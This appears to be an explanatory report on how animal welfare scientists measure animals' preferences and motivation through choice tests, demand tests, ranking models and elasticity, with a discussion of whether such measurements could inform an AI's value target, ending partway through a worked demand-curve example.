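# Measuring what animals want: choice tests, demand studies and their use as inputs to an AI's values

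## Why scientists ask animals what they want

Animal welfare science studies how well animals fare on farms, in laboratories, in zoos and in homes. One of its main methods is to infer what animals want from their behaviour. In a choice test, which many scientists call a preference test, an experimenter offers an animal two or more options and records which one it takes or how long it stays with each. In a demand test, the animal has to work, wait or endure discomfort to get something. The experimenter increases this requirement, for example by requiring more lever presses or adding weight to a door the animal must push, and records how much the animal still obtains.

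Scientists developed choice and demand tests for people who house animals or make rules about housing them. AI is a newer possible user. Anyone who wants a very capable AI to take animals into account has to tell it what they want, and these tests are the most direct source of that information. It is an open question whether the AI could use the results as they stand or would first have to work out what the animals would want if they understood more.

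In this report, "preference" means the result of a choice test in which an animal takes one option more often than another, or stays with it longer. "Motivation" means the strength of an animal's tendency to seek or avoid something. Scientists can't observe motivation directly, so they infer it from behaviour, especially from what the animal will do to reach its goal.

Scientists need such tests because feelings are private. This is true of other people's feelings too, but people can talk and they resemble one another closely. Marian Stamp Dawkins, an Oxford zoologist who helped to pioneer choice tests with hens, started from this point in her 1985 essay *The Scientific Basis for Assessing Suffering in Animals*. She wrote that other species can't tell us what they feel and are much less like us, so we have to work harder to find out.

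Guesswork is a poor substitute for testing what animals want. People rely mainly on sight, while many species rely on smell or hearing, and Franks (2019), in *What do animals want?*, points out that this alone limits what human intuition can tell us about another animal's experience. Franks also warns of circular reasoning, in which people use their own experience to decide what a good life for an animal would be and then confirm it with measurements chosen on that basis. Intuition can mislead people about chicken farming, for example. Dawkins (2012), in *What Do Animals Want?*, describes a trial in which commercial farmers stocked about 2.7 million meat chickens at five densities. Except at the very highest densities, good litter and good air did far more than extra space to prevent lameness and deaths, although the public tends to see crowding as one of the worst problems in chicken sheds.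 The trial measured health and not wants, but Dawkins's choice tests pointed in a similar direction, since somewhere to scratch mattered more to caged hens than additional room.

Physiological measurements are a limited guide to suffering. Corticosteroids, the so-called stress hormones, rise when an animal meets a predator, but also when it expects food or sex. A fox caught for a moment in a thicket shows some frustration, and a fox pacing a small bare cage for months shows a great deal, but no reading of hormones or movements marks the point between them where suffering begins. Dawkins argued in the 1985 essay that these measures leave out how much the treatment matters to the animal itself.

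### Thorpe's buffalo

The formal proposal to ask animals what they want came from a British government committee. After Ruth Harrison attacked intensive farming in *Animal Machines* (1964), the government set up an inquiry under F. W. Rogers Brambell. The Brambell Committee's *Report of the Technical Committee to Enquire into the Welfare of Animals* (1965) included an appendix on how to assess pain and distress, written by one of its members, the Cambridge ethologist W. H. Thorpe. *Preference and Motivation Testing* (Fraser and Matthews, 1997) traces this line of research to that appendix.

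Thorpe's example arose by accident. Early in 1964, a team in Kenya captured a group of African buffalo in a region where the animals could no longer live and moved them to Nairobi National Park. On the way, the buffalo spent time in pens much like cattle yards. After their release into the park, they came back towards the buildings at nightfall and tried to get into the paddocks, and one tried to walk through the French windows of the park director's office. Thorpe supposed that the park, which smelled of lion and leopard, seemed much worse to them than the yards. Since these animals had lived under both conditions, he thought it legitimate to "ask" them which they preferred.

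This is thin evidence about buffalo, because the pens offered food, safety and familiar surroundings all at once, and nobody can say which of these drew the animals back. Thorpe himself saw another problem, that most farm animals have known only one way of living and so have nothing to compare it with. But the idea was easy to turn into an experiment. B. O. Hughes and A. J. Black published the first such experiment on a farm welfare question in 1973. It tested the committee's own advice about cage floors, and the hens slightly preferred the wire that the committee had condemned.

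### From votes to a definition

In *Animal Suffering* (1980), Dawkins addressed how to recognise suffering in an animal. Choice tests were part of the answer because they let animals "vote with their feet", as the 1985 essay puts it. Animals sometimes show a preference even when the experimenter has not offered them a choice. The essay describes an experiment in which A. P. Silverman kept rats and hamsters in glass cylinders and piped in cigarette smoke through a small tube. Many of the animals learned to plug the tube with their own faeces. They clearly disliked something, though Silverman could not tell whether it was the smoke or the draught.

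Choice tests, however, don't show how strong a preference is. An animal may choose one option every time and hardly miss it when it is gone. In *From an animal's point of view*, Dawkins (1990) therefore proposed that how hard an animal will work to reach or escape a situation indicates how it feels about that situation. If an animal keeps working for something as the effort required increases (economists call such demand inelastic), then withholding it is very likely to cause suffering, and whoever designs the animal's housing should provide it first. At this stage, Dawkins still treated the animal's effort as a sign of a feeling.

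By 2004, welfare scientists had a long list of measures and no agreed way to combine them. *Using behaviour to assess animal welfare* (Dawkins, 2004) cut the list to two questions: are the animals healthy, and do they have what they want? The second question treats having what it wants as part of an animal's welfare, not only as a sign of it. Together, the questions replace the word "need", which had meant both what an animal must have to survive and what it is motivated to get or do. A migratory bird in an aviary with plenty of food is healthy and has what it needs to survive, but every autumn it grows restless and repeatedly tries to get out, so it does not have what it wants.

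Dawkins also uses the two questions to judge every other measure of welfare. A natural behaviour, for example, counts towards welfare if it makes the animal healthier or if the animal chooses it or works for it. Otherwise there is no real evidence that it counts. Many people regard natural behaviour as good for an animal more or less by definition, but being chased by a predator is natural too. In *The science of animal suffering*, Dawkins (2008) defines an animal's welfare as being healthy and having what it wants, and says scientists should validate the other measures against these two criteria.

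An experiment in the 2004 paper shows how much weight this puts on preference. Dawkins and colleagues kept pairs of hens for five days in one of two kinds of box. Each box had a compartment with food, water and a nest, joined to a second compartment that had either a bare wire floor, or wood shavings and a tray of sprouting wheat. Hens with the shavings and wheat spent significantly more time in the second compartment, but they also had more stress hormone in their droppings, and their eggshells lost more thickness. Counted equally, these measures would favour bare wire two to one, but Dawkins gives priority to the hens' preference and reads the hormones and the shells as signs of arousal in a place the birds liked. That is persuasive for the hormones, which also rise before food and sex. The shells are less clear, because a thinner shell could also be seen as a slight harm to health, in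 which case the two questions would have different answers.

Dawkins thinks both questions are necessary. Animals move, and much of their behaviour prevents harm before it happens. They get hungry long before they starve and flee long before they are injured. These tendencies evolved in the wild and persist in captivity even where they no longer serve a purpose, so a healthy animal can still badly want something. But acting on its wants can also harm an animal. Dawkins remarked in the 2012 talk that children never want to go to the dentist, so the definition has to include health as a check. *The Science of Animal Welfare* (2021) gives Dawkins's shortest definition of welfare, "health and animals having what they want".

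### Wants or feelings

Dawkins deliberately removed the word "feel" from that definition. In *Animal welfare with and without consciousness* (2017), she gives the full case for this and says her 1990 view, that feelings are the key to welfare, was mistaken.

Scientists ask animals what they want partly because nobody knows how a brain gives rise to experience, a puzzle that the philosopher David Chalmers named the hard problem. Neuroscience has, if anything, made it harder to infer animal feelings from human ones. People often do the same thing through more than one route in the brain, sometimes with awareness and sometimes without. They breathe both consciously and unconsciously, and they react differently to happy and angry faces even when they are unaware of having seen a face. So when an animal behaves as a person would, its behaviour doesn't show whether it is conscious of what is happening.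 Similar behaviour can also involve different brain processing in different species. A rat and a human may look alike as they learn about a flavour, but primates process what a taste is separately from how pleasant it is, and rodents show no such clear separation.

The rest of the case is practical. People who doubt that chickens feel anything can still agree to measure whether chickens are healthy and what they work for, and Dawkins expects this to win over more of them than an appeal to consciousness would. She does not deny that animals are conscious, and in the 2012 talk she argued that admitting our ignorance should leave us open to consciousness in a wide range of species, perhaps including invertebrates. Her position has not softened since. Dawkins (2026), in *Who is Conscious?*, adds that machines already meet, or plausibly soon will, most of the criteria proposed for animal consciousness.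 She takes this as a warning against hasty conclusions about animals.

Ian Duncan, a poultry scientist at the University of Guelph in Canada, holds the opposite view. He and Dawkins wrote together in 1983, when both regarded feelings as a necessary part of welfare. Dawkins then moved towards leaving feelings out, while Duncan came to think that only feelings matter. He wrote in 1993 that feeling ill, rather than being ill, reduces welfare. Duncan (2006), in *The changing concept of animal sentience*, concedes that no one can prove that any organism is sentient, that is, capable of feeling, but he thinks welfare science can manage with less than proof. To judge how a frightened chicken fares, we need to know only that its state is unpleasant and roughly how unpleasant, not whether its fear is like that of a person facing a savage dog. Choice tests and demand tests supply indirect evidence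 of that unpleasantness.

Fraser and Duncan (1998), in *'Pleasures', 'Pains' and Animal Welfare*, describe a theory that feelings are adaptations that motivate behaviour, especially where a flexible or learned response serves an animal better than a reflex. If the unpleasantness of hunger drives an animal to seek food, then the effort it makes to get food is evidence about how unpleasant its hunger is. This inference is only as good as the theory. Dawkins notes that even in humans, both wanting and liking may operate unconsciously, and where they do, effort would not be evidence of feeling.

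The dispute changes little in the laboratory, since both sides run the same tests. They disagree about wants that involve no feeling. On Dawkins's definition, an animal that lacks what it wants has poorer welfare, whatever it feels, if anything. For Duncan, a want without feeling would have no bearing on welfare. Birch (2022), in *Should animal welfare be defined in terms of consciousness?*, traces the tension to the concept of welfare itself, because definitions that mention consciousness better capture why welfare matters morally, while definitions that leave it out make measurements easier to validate. That seems a fair account of their merits. It also means that Dawkins's definition specifies what to measure but doesn't explain why an animal's wants deserve weight. She accepts this, and says that her definition does not replace the ethical view that animals matter in their own right.

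### Value targets and extrapolation

For an AI, the question of what deserves weight arises when its makers choose a value target, which is whatever they build it to promote or respect. In one well-known proposal, the target is a corrected version of what people want. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist at the organisation now called the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, illustrates the correction in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004). Fred asks for box A because he believes it contains the diamond he wants, but the diamond is in box B, so giving him box A would follow his request without helping him. Yudkowsky calls the request for box A Fred's decision, and says that Fred's volition is for box B, because he would ask for that box if he knew where the diamond was.

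Extrapolation goes from a being's decision to its volition, which is what it would want if it knew more, thought better and had reflected. The step is tiny in the case of Fred and the boxes, but it can be much longer. Suppose Fred decides to kill a man named Steve and says he is protecting other people, but his real motive is a hatred he would disown. Yudkowsky would leave the killing out of Fred's volition, because a Fred who was more the person he wishes to be would look back on the plan with horror. Yudkowsky grades extrapolations by their distance from the actual decision, which he calls "ground zero". Fred would readily accept a short-distance extrapolation if somebody explained it to him. He would need long education and argument to accept a medium-distance one, and he would find the result of a long-distance one incomprehensible.

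Yudkowsky's proposal for a superintelligent AI, coherent extrapolated volition, would have the AI model what humanity as a whole would want if people knew more, thought faster, were more the people they wished to be and had "grown up farther together". The AI would act where those extrapolated wishes agree and leave options open where they diverge.

Someone has to choose the extrapolation base, the set of beings whose wants serve as the starting point. Yudkowsky's base is the billions of humans now alive. Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, a later summary of the idea, likewise refers to "currently existing humans". Yudkowsky leaves chimpanzees for a later round, when the extrapolated majority of humans could vote on whether to admit them. He also suggests that once the AI extrapolates people's moral growth, they might see the present practice of keeping chimpanzees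 in cages as a crime. Under this scheme, animals' wants reach the AI only through human concern for animals, at least at first. Some later writers would put animals into the base directly and extrapolate their wants too.

Another option is for the AI to use animals' preferences as measured in experiments, without working out what the animals would want under ideal conditions. These are unextrapolated preferences. If hens in a sound experiment spend more time on one floor than on another, the AI records only that they prefer that floor.

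A corrected preference, which an experimenter measures after removing a specific defect in the test, falls between an animal's uncorrected choice and an extrapolated preference. When Dawkins first let hens from battery cages choose between a cage and an outdoor run, some walked into the cage, probably because they did not know what the run was. After a few minutes' experience of the run, they chose it. An experimenter who gives every hen those minutes before counting its choices corrects for this ignorance while still letting the hen choose. But free-range flocks have higher death rates than indoor flocks, and no hen can learn that from a few minutes on the grass. An experimenter who asks what a hen would choose if it could understand those death rates has started to extrapolate.

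## Choice tests: which option an animal prefers

An experimenter makes many decisions in a choice test, such as whether to let a hen explore the run before counting her choices, and each can change the result. Kirkden and Pajor (2006), in *Using preference, motivation and aversion tests to ask scientific questions*, separate four research questions: whether an animal is motivated to get or avoid something, whether it prefers one option to another, how strong the motivation or preference is, and whether any of this changes with the animal's state or surroundings. Choice tests are mainly good for finding out which option the animal prefers, and most follow one of three designs.

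### Mazes, open doors and remembered places

A T-maze is a corridor that ends in a left and a right turn, with a different option at the end of each arm. The experimenter releases the animal at the foot of the T, lets it turn one way, and usually keeps it with its choice for a fixed time before the next trial. The experimenter records each turn and sometimes how long the animal took to decide. If a hen that knows both arms turns towards litter in nine trials out of ten, whichever side the litter is on, she prefers a short stay on litter to a short stay with the alternative, at that time of day and in that state. This doesn't establish that she would rather live on litter. The maze also works poorly for some species. Well-fed mice often alternate between the arms even when one arm holds something they like, probably because they lose little by exploring.

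In a free-access test, the animal spends hours or days in two or more connected compartments, and cameras or sensors record how long it stays in each. The experimenter concludes that it prefers the compartment where it spends more time. Long recordings can reveal preferences that an animal has only some of the time. Fraser and Matthews describe a 48-hour test in which gerbils clearly preferred dim light for sleeping but not at other times. But time is an imperfect measure of value. People spend much less time in the bathroom than in the bedroom and would not want to lose either. Christine Nicol found that hens with a range of cage sizes always spent some time in the sizes they liked less, perhaps because hens differ, because a hen's preference changes over the day, or because hens like to check on their surroundings.

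Conditioned place preference, which pharmacologists use to study how addictive drugs are, differs from both of these designs because the option is absent when the animal chooses. The experimenter makes two compartments look different, then repeatedly confines the animal in one with something pleasant or unpleasant and in the other without it. During the test, both compartments are empty, the animal moves freely between them, and the experimenter records how long it spends in each. An animal that favours the side where it used to receive a drug has learned to associate that place with something rewarding.

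Dixon, Sandilands and colleagues (2013), in *Conditioned place preference or aversion as animal welfare assessment tools*, tried this design on hungry broiler breeders, the parents of meat chickens. Farmers may feed these birds only a third of what they would eat, because birds that grow too fast go lame and die early. The researchers kept food out of the test because seeing and smelling it can make a bird hungrier, and its choice may then reflect that added hunger more than the conditions it has been living in. In the first experiment, 90 pairs of birds received the standard ration on one side of the pen and double that ration on the other, and they switched sides every few days. In ten-minute tests without food, they showed no reliable overall preference for the double-ration side. Tripling the ration in later experiments made little difference.

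The birds strongly preferred whichever side they had not just been living on. They spent about 69 per cent of the test on the double-ration side if they had just come from the other side, and about 36 per cent if they had just been living on it. Dixon and colleagues think the birds were looking for food in a new place. Birds on such rations will peck a key many times for extra food, so the weak preference for the double-ration side does not mean that they hardly care how much they eat. A clear place preference is informative, but the lack of one may only mean that the animal did not learn the association or had something more urgent to do.

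### Floors, cages and runs

Hughes and Black's 1973 experiment on cage floors was a free-access test. The Brambell Committee had condemned "chicken wire", a fine hexagonal netting that it thought hens' feet were poorly adapted to grip, and had recommended a heavier rectangular mesh. Fraser and Matthews report that Hughes and Black built cages in two sections, put a different floor in each and recorded where the hens spent their time. The hens slightly preferred the chicken wire. Photographs taken from under the cages suggest that this was because fine mesh touches the foot at more points and so spreads the bird's weight. The slight preference is evidence that the committee's new floor would have done little for hens. It is weaker evidence that hens are content on chicken wire, because they could not reject all the floors on offer.

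*Do hens suffer in battery cages?* (Dawkins, 1977) describes experiments in which hens chose between a battery cage and a quite different environment. In one experiment, the hens had free access to a cage and a larger pen for 12 hours and showed no preference. This surprised Dawkins, who suggested that the hens might not have regarded the two as very different, since both were indoors and the pen mainly offered more room and a floor of wood shavings. In another experiment, the hens stood in a corridor with a view of a battery cage at one end and an outdoor run at the other, and they stayed for five minutes in whichever they entered. They clearly preferred the run.

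These experiments differed in both the alternative to the cage and the design of the test, so on their own they don't show which difference mattered. Whether the door is open can greatly affect the result.

In the free-access test, a hen could leave the cage whenever she liked, unlike a hen on a battery farm. Shutting her in for five minutes is closer to farm conditions, though still much shorter than a year of confinement.

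Accounts differ on how many of the hens that had lived in cages chose the cage before they were familiar with the run. Fraser and Matthews write that these hens tended to choose the cage, while Dawkins recalled in the 1985 essay that only a few did. Hens that had lived outdoors consistently preferred the run by a wide margin.

If hens prefer a run to a cage, the result doesn't show whether they wanted the space, the daylight or the ground. Dawkins (1978), in *Welfare and the structure of a battery cage*, separated the effects of space and flooring. Hens preferred a large bare cage to a small bare one, and a grass floor to a wire one. When they had to choose between a small cage with grass and a larger one with wire, they entered the small one. This ranks the small grass cage first, the large wire cage second and the small wire cage last.

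### From pairs to a ranking

With more options, experimenters need a systematic way to combine the pairs. Many use the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each option a positive number, its worth. If A has worth a and B has worth b, the chance that the animal chooses A over B is

P(A over B) = a / (a + b)

An animal chooses each of two options half the time if they have equal worth, and if one has three times the worth of the other, the animal chooses it three-quarters of the time. Only the ratios between the worths matter, so scientists usually scale them to add up to 1.

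Suppose an animal chooses A over B in 8 of 10 trials, and B over C in 8 of 10. Odds of 8 to 2 mean that A's worth, a, is four times B's worth, b, which is four times C's worth, c. So a is sixteen times c, and the model predicts that the animal will choose A over C in 16/17 of trials, or about 94 per cent, although the experimenter has never offered that pair. Scaled to add up to 1, the worths are about 0.76, 0.19 and 0.05.

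Suppose the experimenter then offers A against C, and A wins only 5 times in 10. If the worths were exactly right, a result this low would occur about once in 7,000 attempts. But ten trials give only a rough estimate. If the true rates for the other two pairs were 65 per cent, the model would predict about 78 per cent for A over C, and A would win 5 or fewer of 10 trials about one time in twenty, so it makes sense to run more trials.

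If the even split persisted over hundreds of trials, no set of worths could fit all three pairs. The split would also break transitivity, the rule that an animal which prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C. The animal might be comparing A with B on one feature, such as warmth, and A with C on another, such as softness. Its condition might have changed between the tests. Or an option's value might depend on what else is on offer, which the model rules out. Bateson (2004), in *Mechanisms of decision-making and the interpretation of choice tests*, points out that most choice tests implicitly rule this out too. A cycle, in which the animal chose C over A more often than not, would be worse because the three options would then have no order at all.

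A group's preferences can also form a cycle when every animal in it is consistent. If a third of a flock ranks the options A, B, C, another third B, C, A, and the rest C, A, B, then two-thirds of the flock prefer A to B, two-thirds prefer B to C, and two-thirds prefer C to A. Researchers therefore have to check transitivity in each animal separately.

In *Consistency, transitivity and inter-relationships between measures of choice in environmental preference tests*, Browne, Caplen and colleagues (2010) tested how consistent and transitive the choices of 56 hens were. Over 40 weeks, the hens lived in three environments, experienced in pairs, and after each pair every hen chose between the two six times in a T-maze. The hens' choices within a pair were far more consistent than chance, although they did not all prefer the same environment. Hens that chose more consistently also decided faster.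 Across the three pairs, the researchers found "some evidence" that the hens' choices were more transitive than chance.

A hen that chose at random would look transitive three-quarters of the time, because three pairs with a clear winner in each can turn out in eight ways and only two of them are cycles (A over B, B over C, C over A, or the reverse). A hen's tastes may also change over 40 weeks, which would look like inconsistency. The study is good evidence that an individual hen has stable preferences between two places she knows, and weaker evidence that she values all three on a single scale.

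Results from mice are more mixed. In *Rating enrichment items by female group-housed laboratory mice*, Hobbiesiefken, Urmersbach and colleagues (2023) tested 12 mice in three groups of four. Each group lived in two cages joined by a tube, where sensors read a chip under each mouse's skin whenever the mouse crossed. Both cages had food, water, bedding and a shelter, and the researchers added a different enrichment item to each. They tested each pair of items for 46 hours, swapping the items between the cages halfway through. The mice had already lived with such items for 43 weeks, so novelty was unlikely to have affected their choices much.

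The experimenters ranked five items in each of three categories, so an item no better or worse than the others would have a worth of 0.20. Among the items that made mice work for millet seeds, a hanging lattice ball scored highest, at 0.51. It also held strips of paper, which the mice pulled out and used in their nests, and that may be why they favoured its cage even while resting. The gaps were small in the other two categories, where the best climbing item, a rope, scored 0.24 and the two best shelters scored 0.25.

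Hobbiesiefken and colleagues also counted cycles in each mouse's choices. They found them in 13 per cent of the possible triplets of foraging items, 28 per cent for climbing and other structural items, and 25 per cent for shelters. Random choices would produce cycles in 25 per cent of triplets. By this measure, individual mice had something like an order for the foraging items and no detectable order for the rest. The researchers suggest that the items within a category were too similar in value, which is plausible, since all the shelters were adequate places to sleep. The model still assigns each item a worth in such cases, so a reader who sees only the list of worths could mistake it for the mice's own ranking.

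The 12 mice also did not choose independently. Any two mice in a group spent about 70 per cent of their time in the same cage, and a shared nest on one side could have kept all four there. However, they rarely followed one another through the tube, and only about 1.4 per cent of crossings came within a second of a companion's.

### How the set-up changes the answer

Whether pigs prefer straw bedding to bare concrete depends on the circumstances. When David Fraser tested this in 1985, the results were very inconsistent, and later experiments, which Fraser and Matthews review, explained why. Pigs are strongly attracted to straw when they are foraging but nearly indifferent to it when they are eating from a feeder or drinking. They like to rest on it in a cool room but avoid it in a warm one. Sows want it much more just before they give birth, when they would normally build a nest. An AI that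 used pigs' measured preferences would therefore need a record of when and under what conditions pigs choose straw. A single number would average over these conditions and could be wrong for a particular pig in a warm room.

The shape of the apparatus can even reverse a result. Two teams tested whether sows prefer a narrow or a wide stall for farrowing (giving birth). Baxter (1991) put four solid partitions in the middle of a large room to make three stalls, open at both ends, that were 550, 950 and 1,350 millimetres wide. The sows used the narrowest stall most, and Baxter concluded that they prefer small farrowing sites. Phillips and colleagues (1992) arranged stalls 450, 750 and 1,200 millimetres wide around a central area, and their sows strongly preferred the widest.

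Fraser and Matthews offer two explanations. Baxter's stalls had walls only at the sides, so a narrow one hid the sow better, and she may have been choosing shelter. Sows could also walk straight through Baxter's stalls but had to back out of the other team's, which is harder in a tight space. Either way, both teams may have measured a real preference, but at least one may have misidentified what the sows preferred. Fraser and Matthews recommend repeating an experiment with somewhat different methods before trusting its conclusion, and these two studies support that advice.

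Another remedy is to vary one feature at a time. In tests of loading ramps, pigs had clear preferences about slope and surface grip and seemed indifferent to the other features. A related approach is to offer many products and look for the properties that the popular ones share. Given a range of floors, weaned pigs tended to choose those with good grip, while very young piglets chose those that would not draw heat from their bodies. Such results are more useful than a ranking of products because they help predict whether pigs would like an untested floor.

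A preference for the familiar can last much longer than it did in Dawkins's hens. Phillips and colleagues (1996) kept sows for three weeks in an apparatus with several types of flooring. At first the sows strongly preferred the concrete they knew to metal and plastic. This preference faded as they gained experience of the other floors, perhaps because a heavy animal needs practice before it feels secure standing up and lying down on a new surface. A test lasting only a few days would have shown a strong preference for concrete. There is no general rule for how much experience is enough, so the safest course is to continue testing until the choices stop changing. Unfamiliarity can also attract an animal, as it did Dixon's hungry chickens, so experimenters can't correct for it by assuming that animals always undervalue what is new.

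### Order without strength

Even a sound ranking doesn't show how strong the animal's preferences are. Fraser and Matthews explain that choice tests are unusually good at detecting small preferences, because the same animals meet all the options at the same time and in nearly the same place, so few other differences obscure the result. A statistically significant preference may therefore be trivial.

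The worths in the Bradley–Terry model measure how reliably one option beats another, not how strongly it is preferred. A shopper who always buys the cheaper of two identical tins will do so even when the difference is a penny. Because the cheaper tin is chosen every time, the model sets no upper limit on how many times more it is worth. Large differences in value probably make choices more consistent, but so do small differences that are easy to notice. Hobbiesiefken and colleagues accordingly say their ranking does not measure how strongly the mice were motivated.

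A choice test ranks the options but doesn't show whether any of them is good. An animal may dislike every option and choose the one it dislikes least, or it may reject one it would have been content with. To find out how much a hen wants litter, an experimenter has to make her give something up for it, such as food when she is hungry.

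## Demand tests: how hard an animal will work

In 1983, Dawkins published two experiments on how much hens want litter, the loose material in which they scratch and dustbathe. Fraser and Matthews describe the first, in which she trained hens to enter two cages from a single choice point. One cage had litter but no food, and the other had food but no litter. The hens chose between them after 0, 3 or 12 hours without food. Kahnau, Habedank and colleagues (2020) report in *Behavioral Methods for Severity Assessment* that the hens normally preferred the litter, but preferred the food when they had gone without it. Their motivation to dustbathe seemed about as strong as their motivation to eat after three hours without food.

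If all the hens had been equally hungry, the experiment would have shown only which cage they preferred. Dawkins varied their hunger to look for the point where their motivations for food and litter balanced, which would let her express the value of litter in hours without food. This unit is awkward because twelve hours without food may not make a hen four times as hungry as three hours do, and the balance point would probably move if the hens had also gone without litter for a week.

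In the second experiment, Dawkins gave hens access to two adjoining cages, one with food and water and one with only litter, for 2, 4 or 8 hours a day. They had no access to food or litter at other times. The hens spent considerable time on the litter when they had 8 hours, but gave up some of that time to feed when they had only 2.

Dawkins found no evidence in either experiment that hens treat litter as a necessity, though she regarded the results as preliminary. But in a later study, *Quantifying the environmental requirements of layer hens by behavioural demand functions* (Matthews, Temple and Foster, 1994), hens worked as readily for peat litter as for food. A review, *Operant animal welfare* (Patterson-Kane, Pittman and Pajor, 2008), found that hens tend to work little for dustbathing litter unless they can see it while they work, which may be one reason for such differences.

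Dawkins took the idea of a necessity from economics, where a demand curve plots how much of a good people buy at each price. Stephen Lea had already brought this approach into psychology in a 1978 review, *The psychology and economics of demand*. Animals have no money, but they have limited time and energy, so an experimenter can plot the results of a demand test the same way, with work or discomfort in place of price.

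### Ways of charging a price

Psychologists had long trained animals to press levers or peck keys for food. In these operant tasks, the experimenter can make an animal work harder by requiring more presses for each reward. The presses can be counted exactly, but the action may have little to do with the reward. Hens find food by pecking and enter new places by walking, yet in an experiment by Lagadic and Faure they had to peck a key to move a motorised barrier and enlarge their cage. Fraser and Matthews ask whether the hens would have seemed keener on extra space if they could have walked to it.

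A weighted push-door is a more natural obstacle for an animal trying to get somewhere, but it can change the value of what lies behind it. Patterson-Kane and colleagues describe an experiment by Hutson and Haskell with sows, which usually prefer to give birth on soil. When the sows had to work to open a door to a room with a soil floor, they still earned similar amounts of access, but they gave birth as often on concrete as on soil. The reviewers suggest that the door made access to the soil seem less safe and certain.

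A narrow gap also takes effort to get through, but it never shuts. Bubier let hens move between several cages with different resources and then narrowed the entrances. The hens spent less time on grass and near other hens, but as much time as before with food, a nest, a perch or woodchips. This method separates weak preferences from strong ones with very little equipment. However, it is hard to measure how many times more effort one gap takes than another, so gaps are less suitable for drawing a demand curve.

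Even an exact count of lever presses means little on its own. Patterson-Kane and colleagues point out that the count depends largely on the apparatus, since a stiff lever will get fewer presses than a light one. They recommend testing each resource alongside one of known high value, such as food for a hungry animal, and one of low value, such as an empty cage. Many resources fall between the two, and there is no agreed way to place them on a common scale, though elasticity is an attempt to provide one.

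### Elasticity

The elasticity of demand is the percentage change in the amount obtained for a one per cent change in price. If the price rises by 10 per cent and consumption falls by 20 per cent, the elasticity is −2. Newman and Ferrario (2020), in *An improved demand curve for analysis of food or drug consumption*, write this for a small change in price P and quantity Q as

E = (dQ/Q) / (dP/P) = d log Q / d log P

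The two forms are equal because a small change in the logarithm of a quantity is proportional to the percentage change in the quantity itself. On a graph with logarithmic axes, elasticity is therefore the slope of the demand curve. Between two measured points, the average slope is

E = (log Q₂ − log Q₁) / (log P₂ − log P₁)

Matthews and Ladewig (1994), in *Environmental requirements of pigs measured by behavioural demand functions*, used such slopes to compare three rewards. Individual pigs worked in daily sessions for food, for contact with another pig or simply for a door to open. They had to press a plate with the snout 1, 2, 5, 10, 15, 20 or 30 times for each reward. The slope was shallowest for food and steepest for the door, with contact in between. When food required more presses, the pigs pressed more and so kept their intake fairly constant. When contact required more presses, they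 did not press enough to make up for the increase, and got less contact.

Suppose that as the number of presses required for each reward rises from 1 to 30, the food a pig obtains falls from 100 units to 90 and its contact falls from 100 units to 30. In base-ten logarithms, the requirement has risen by log 30, or 1.477. Food has changed by log 0.9, or −0.046, and dividing this by 1.477 gives an elasticity of about −0.03. Contact has changed by log 0.3, or −0.523, which gives an elasticity of about −0.35.

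Economists put the boundary between inelastic and elastic demand at an elasticity of −1, where total spending stays the same as the price rises. By that standard, the pig's demand is inelastic for both rewards, because its total presses rise from 100 to 2,700 for food and from 100 to 900 for contact. Its demand for contact would count as elastic over this range only if it ended up with fewer than 3.3 units. We therefore learn little from the label "inelastic" here, and more from the fact that the pig maintains its food much more strictly than its contact. For comparison, Newman and Ferrario quote estimates for human buyers of about −0.4 for cigarettes and −3.8 for soft drinks.

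Welfare scientists have often defined these terms less strictly. In the 1990 paper, Dawkins called demand elastic if a price rise reduces the amount obtained, and inelastic if it changes the amount little. She added that people sometimes call goods with elastic demand luxuries and goods with inelastic demand necessities. By these definitions, the pig's demand for contact would be elastic, and contact would be a luxury.

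Economists, however, define luxuries by income elasticity, the percentage change in the amount bought for a one per cent change in income. A good is a luxury if its income elasticity is above 1, which means that people spend a larger share of their income on it as they get richer. Price elasticity doesn't show whether a good is a luxury. Demand for one brand of peanut butter is very sensitive to price because shoppers can switch brands, but that doesn't make peanut butter a luxury. Mason, Cooper and Clarebrough's *Using economic techniques to assess what animals value* therefore treats the two elasticities as separate measures, alongside reservation price (the most work an animal will do for a resource) and consumer surplus (the area under its demand curve).

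Dawkins's second experiment was closer to a test of income than of price. Each minute on litter always left the hen one minute less for other activities, but the experiment varied her total time. If hens with four times as long in the apparatus spent more than four times as long on litter, litter would be a luxury in the economist's sense. It could still be important to them, since the result would mean only that hens feed first when they have little time.

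### Why elasticity changes along the curve

A single figure for elasticity is an average over the prices in the test. Newman and Ferrario explain why the slope is rarely constant. When a reward requires almost no work, an animal takes as much as it wants and then stops. If the price rises slightly, the animal does the extra work and takes the same amount, so elasticity is close to zero. At a high enough price it takes less, and if each reward required a million presses it would get none, because no animal could press that often in the time available.

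The total work an animal does, W, is the price multiplied by the quantity, PQ. Its rate of change as the price rises is

dW/dP = Q(1 + E)

When the elasticity of demand, E, is between 0 and −1, the animal works more as the price (the work required per reward) rises. When E is below −1, it works less as the price rises. Its total effort therefore peaks where E equals −1, and researchers call the price at that point Pmax. Pmax lets them compare rewards without relying on the slope over an arbitrary range of prices.

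Hursh and Roma (2015), in *Behavioral Economics and the Analysis of Consumption and Choice*, describe rhesus monkeys that worked for food pellets or saccharin-sweetened water, with each reward requiring from 10 to 372 responses. As the requirement rose, the monkeys' total work for food increased over a broad range, while their work for saccharin generally decreased. This difference may be partly because the monkeys had another source of water but no other food. Demand for every reward becomes elastic once the requirement is high enough. A test that stopped at 30 presses per reward could therefore make a resource look like a necessity even if most of the demand for it would disappear at 60.

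### The exponential model

In 2008, Steven Hursh and Alan Silberberg proposed an equation for the whole curve:

log Q = log Q₀ + k(e^(−αQ₀C) − 1)

Here Q is the amount the animal obtains, and C is the work required for each reward, for example in lever presses. Q₀ is the amount it would take if no work were required. The constant k sets the range of the curve in powers of ten, so if k is 2, consumption can fall no lower than a hundredth of Q₀. Logarithms are to base ten, and e is about 2.718. α determines how quickly consumption falls as C rises. When C is zero, the expression in brackets is zero and Q equals Q₀. As C grows, that expression approaches −1 and log Q approaches log Q₀ − k.

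Differentiating the equation gives the elasticity at any price:

E = −2.303 k × αQ₀C × e^(−αQ₀C)

With Q₀ = 100, k = 2 and α = 0.0001, the model comes close to the invented figures for the pig's contact with a companion.

| Price (presses) | Amount obtained | Total presses | Elasticity at that price |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95.5 | 96 | −0.05 |
| 10 | 64.5 | 645 | −0.42 |
| 30 | 30.3 | 909 | −1.02 |
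| 100 | 5.4 | 544 | −1.69 |

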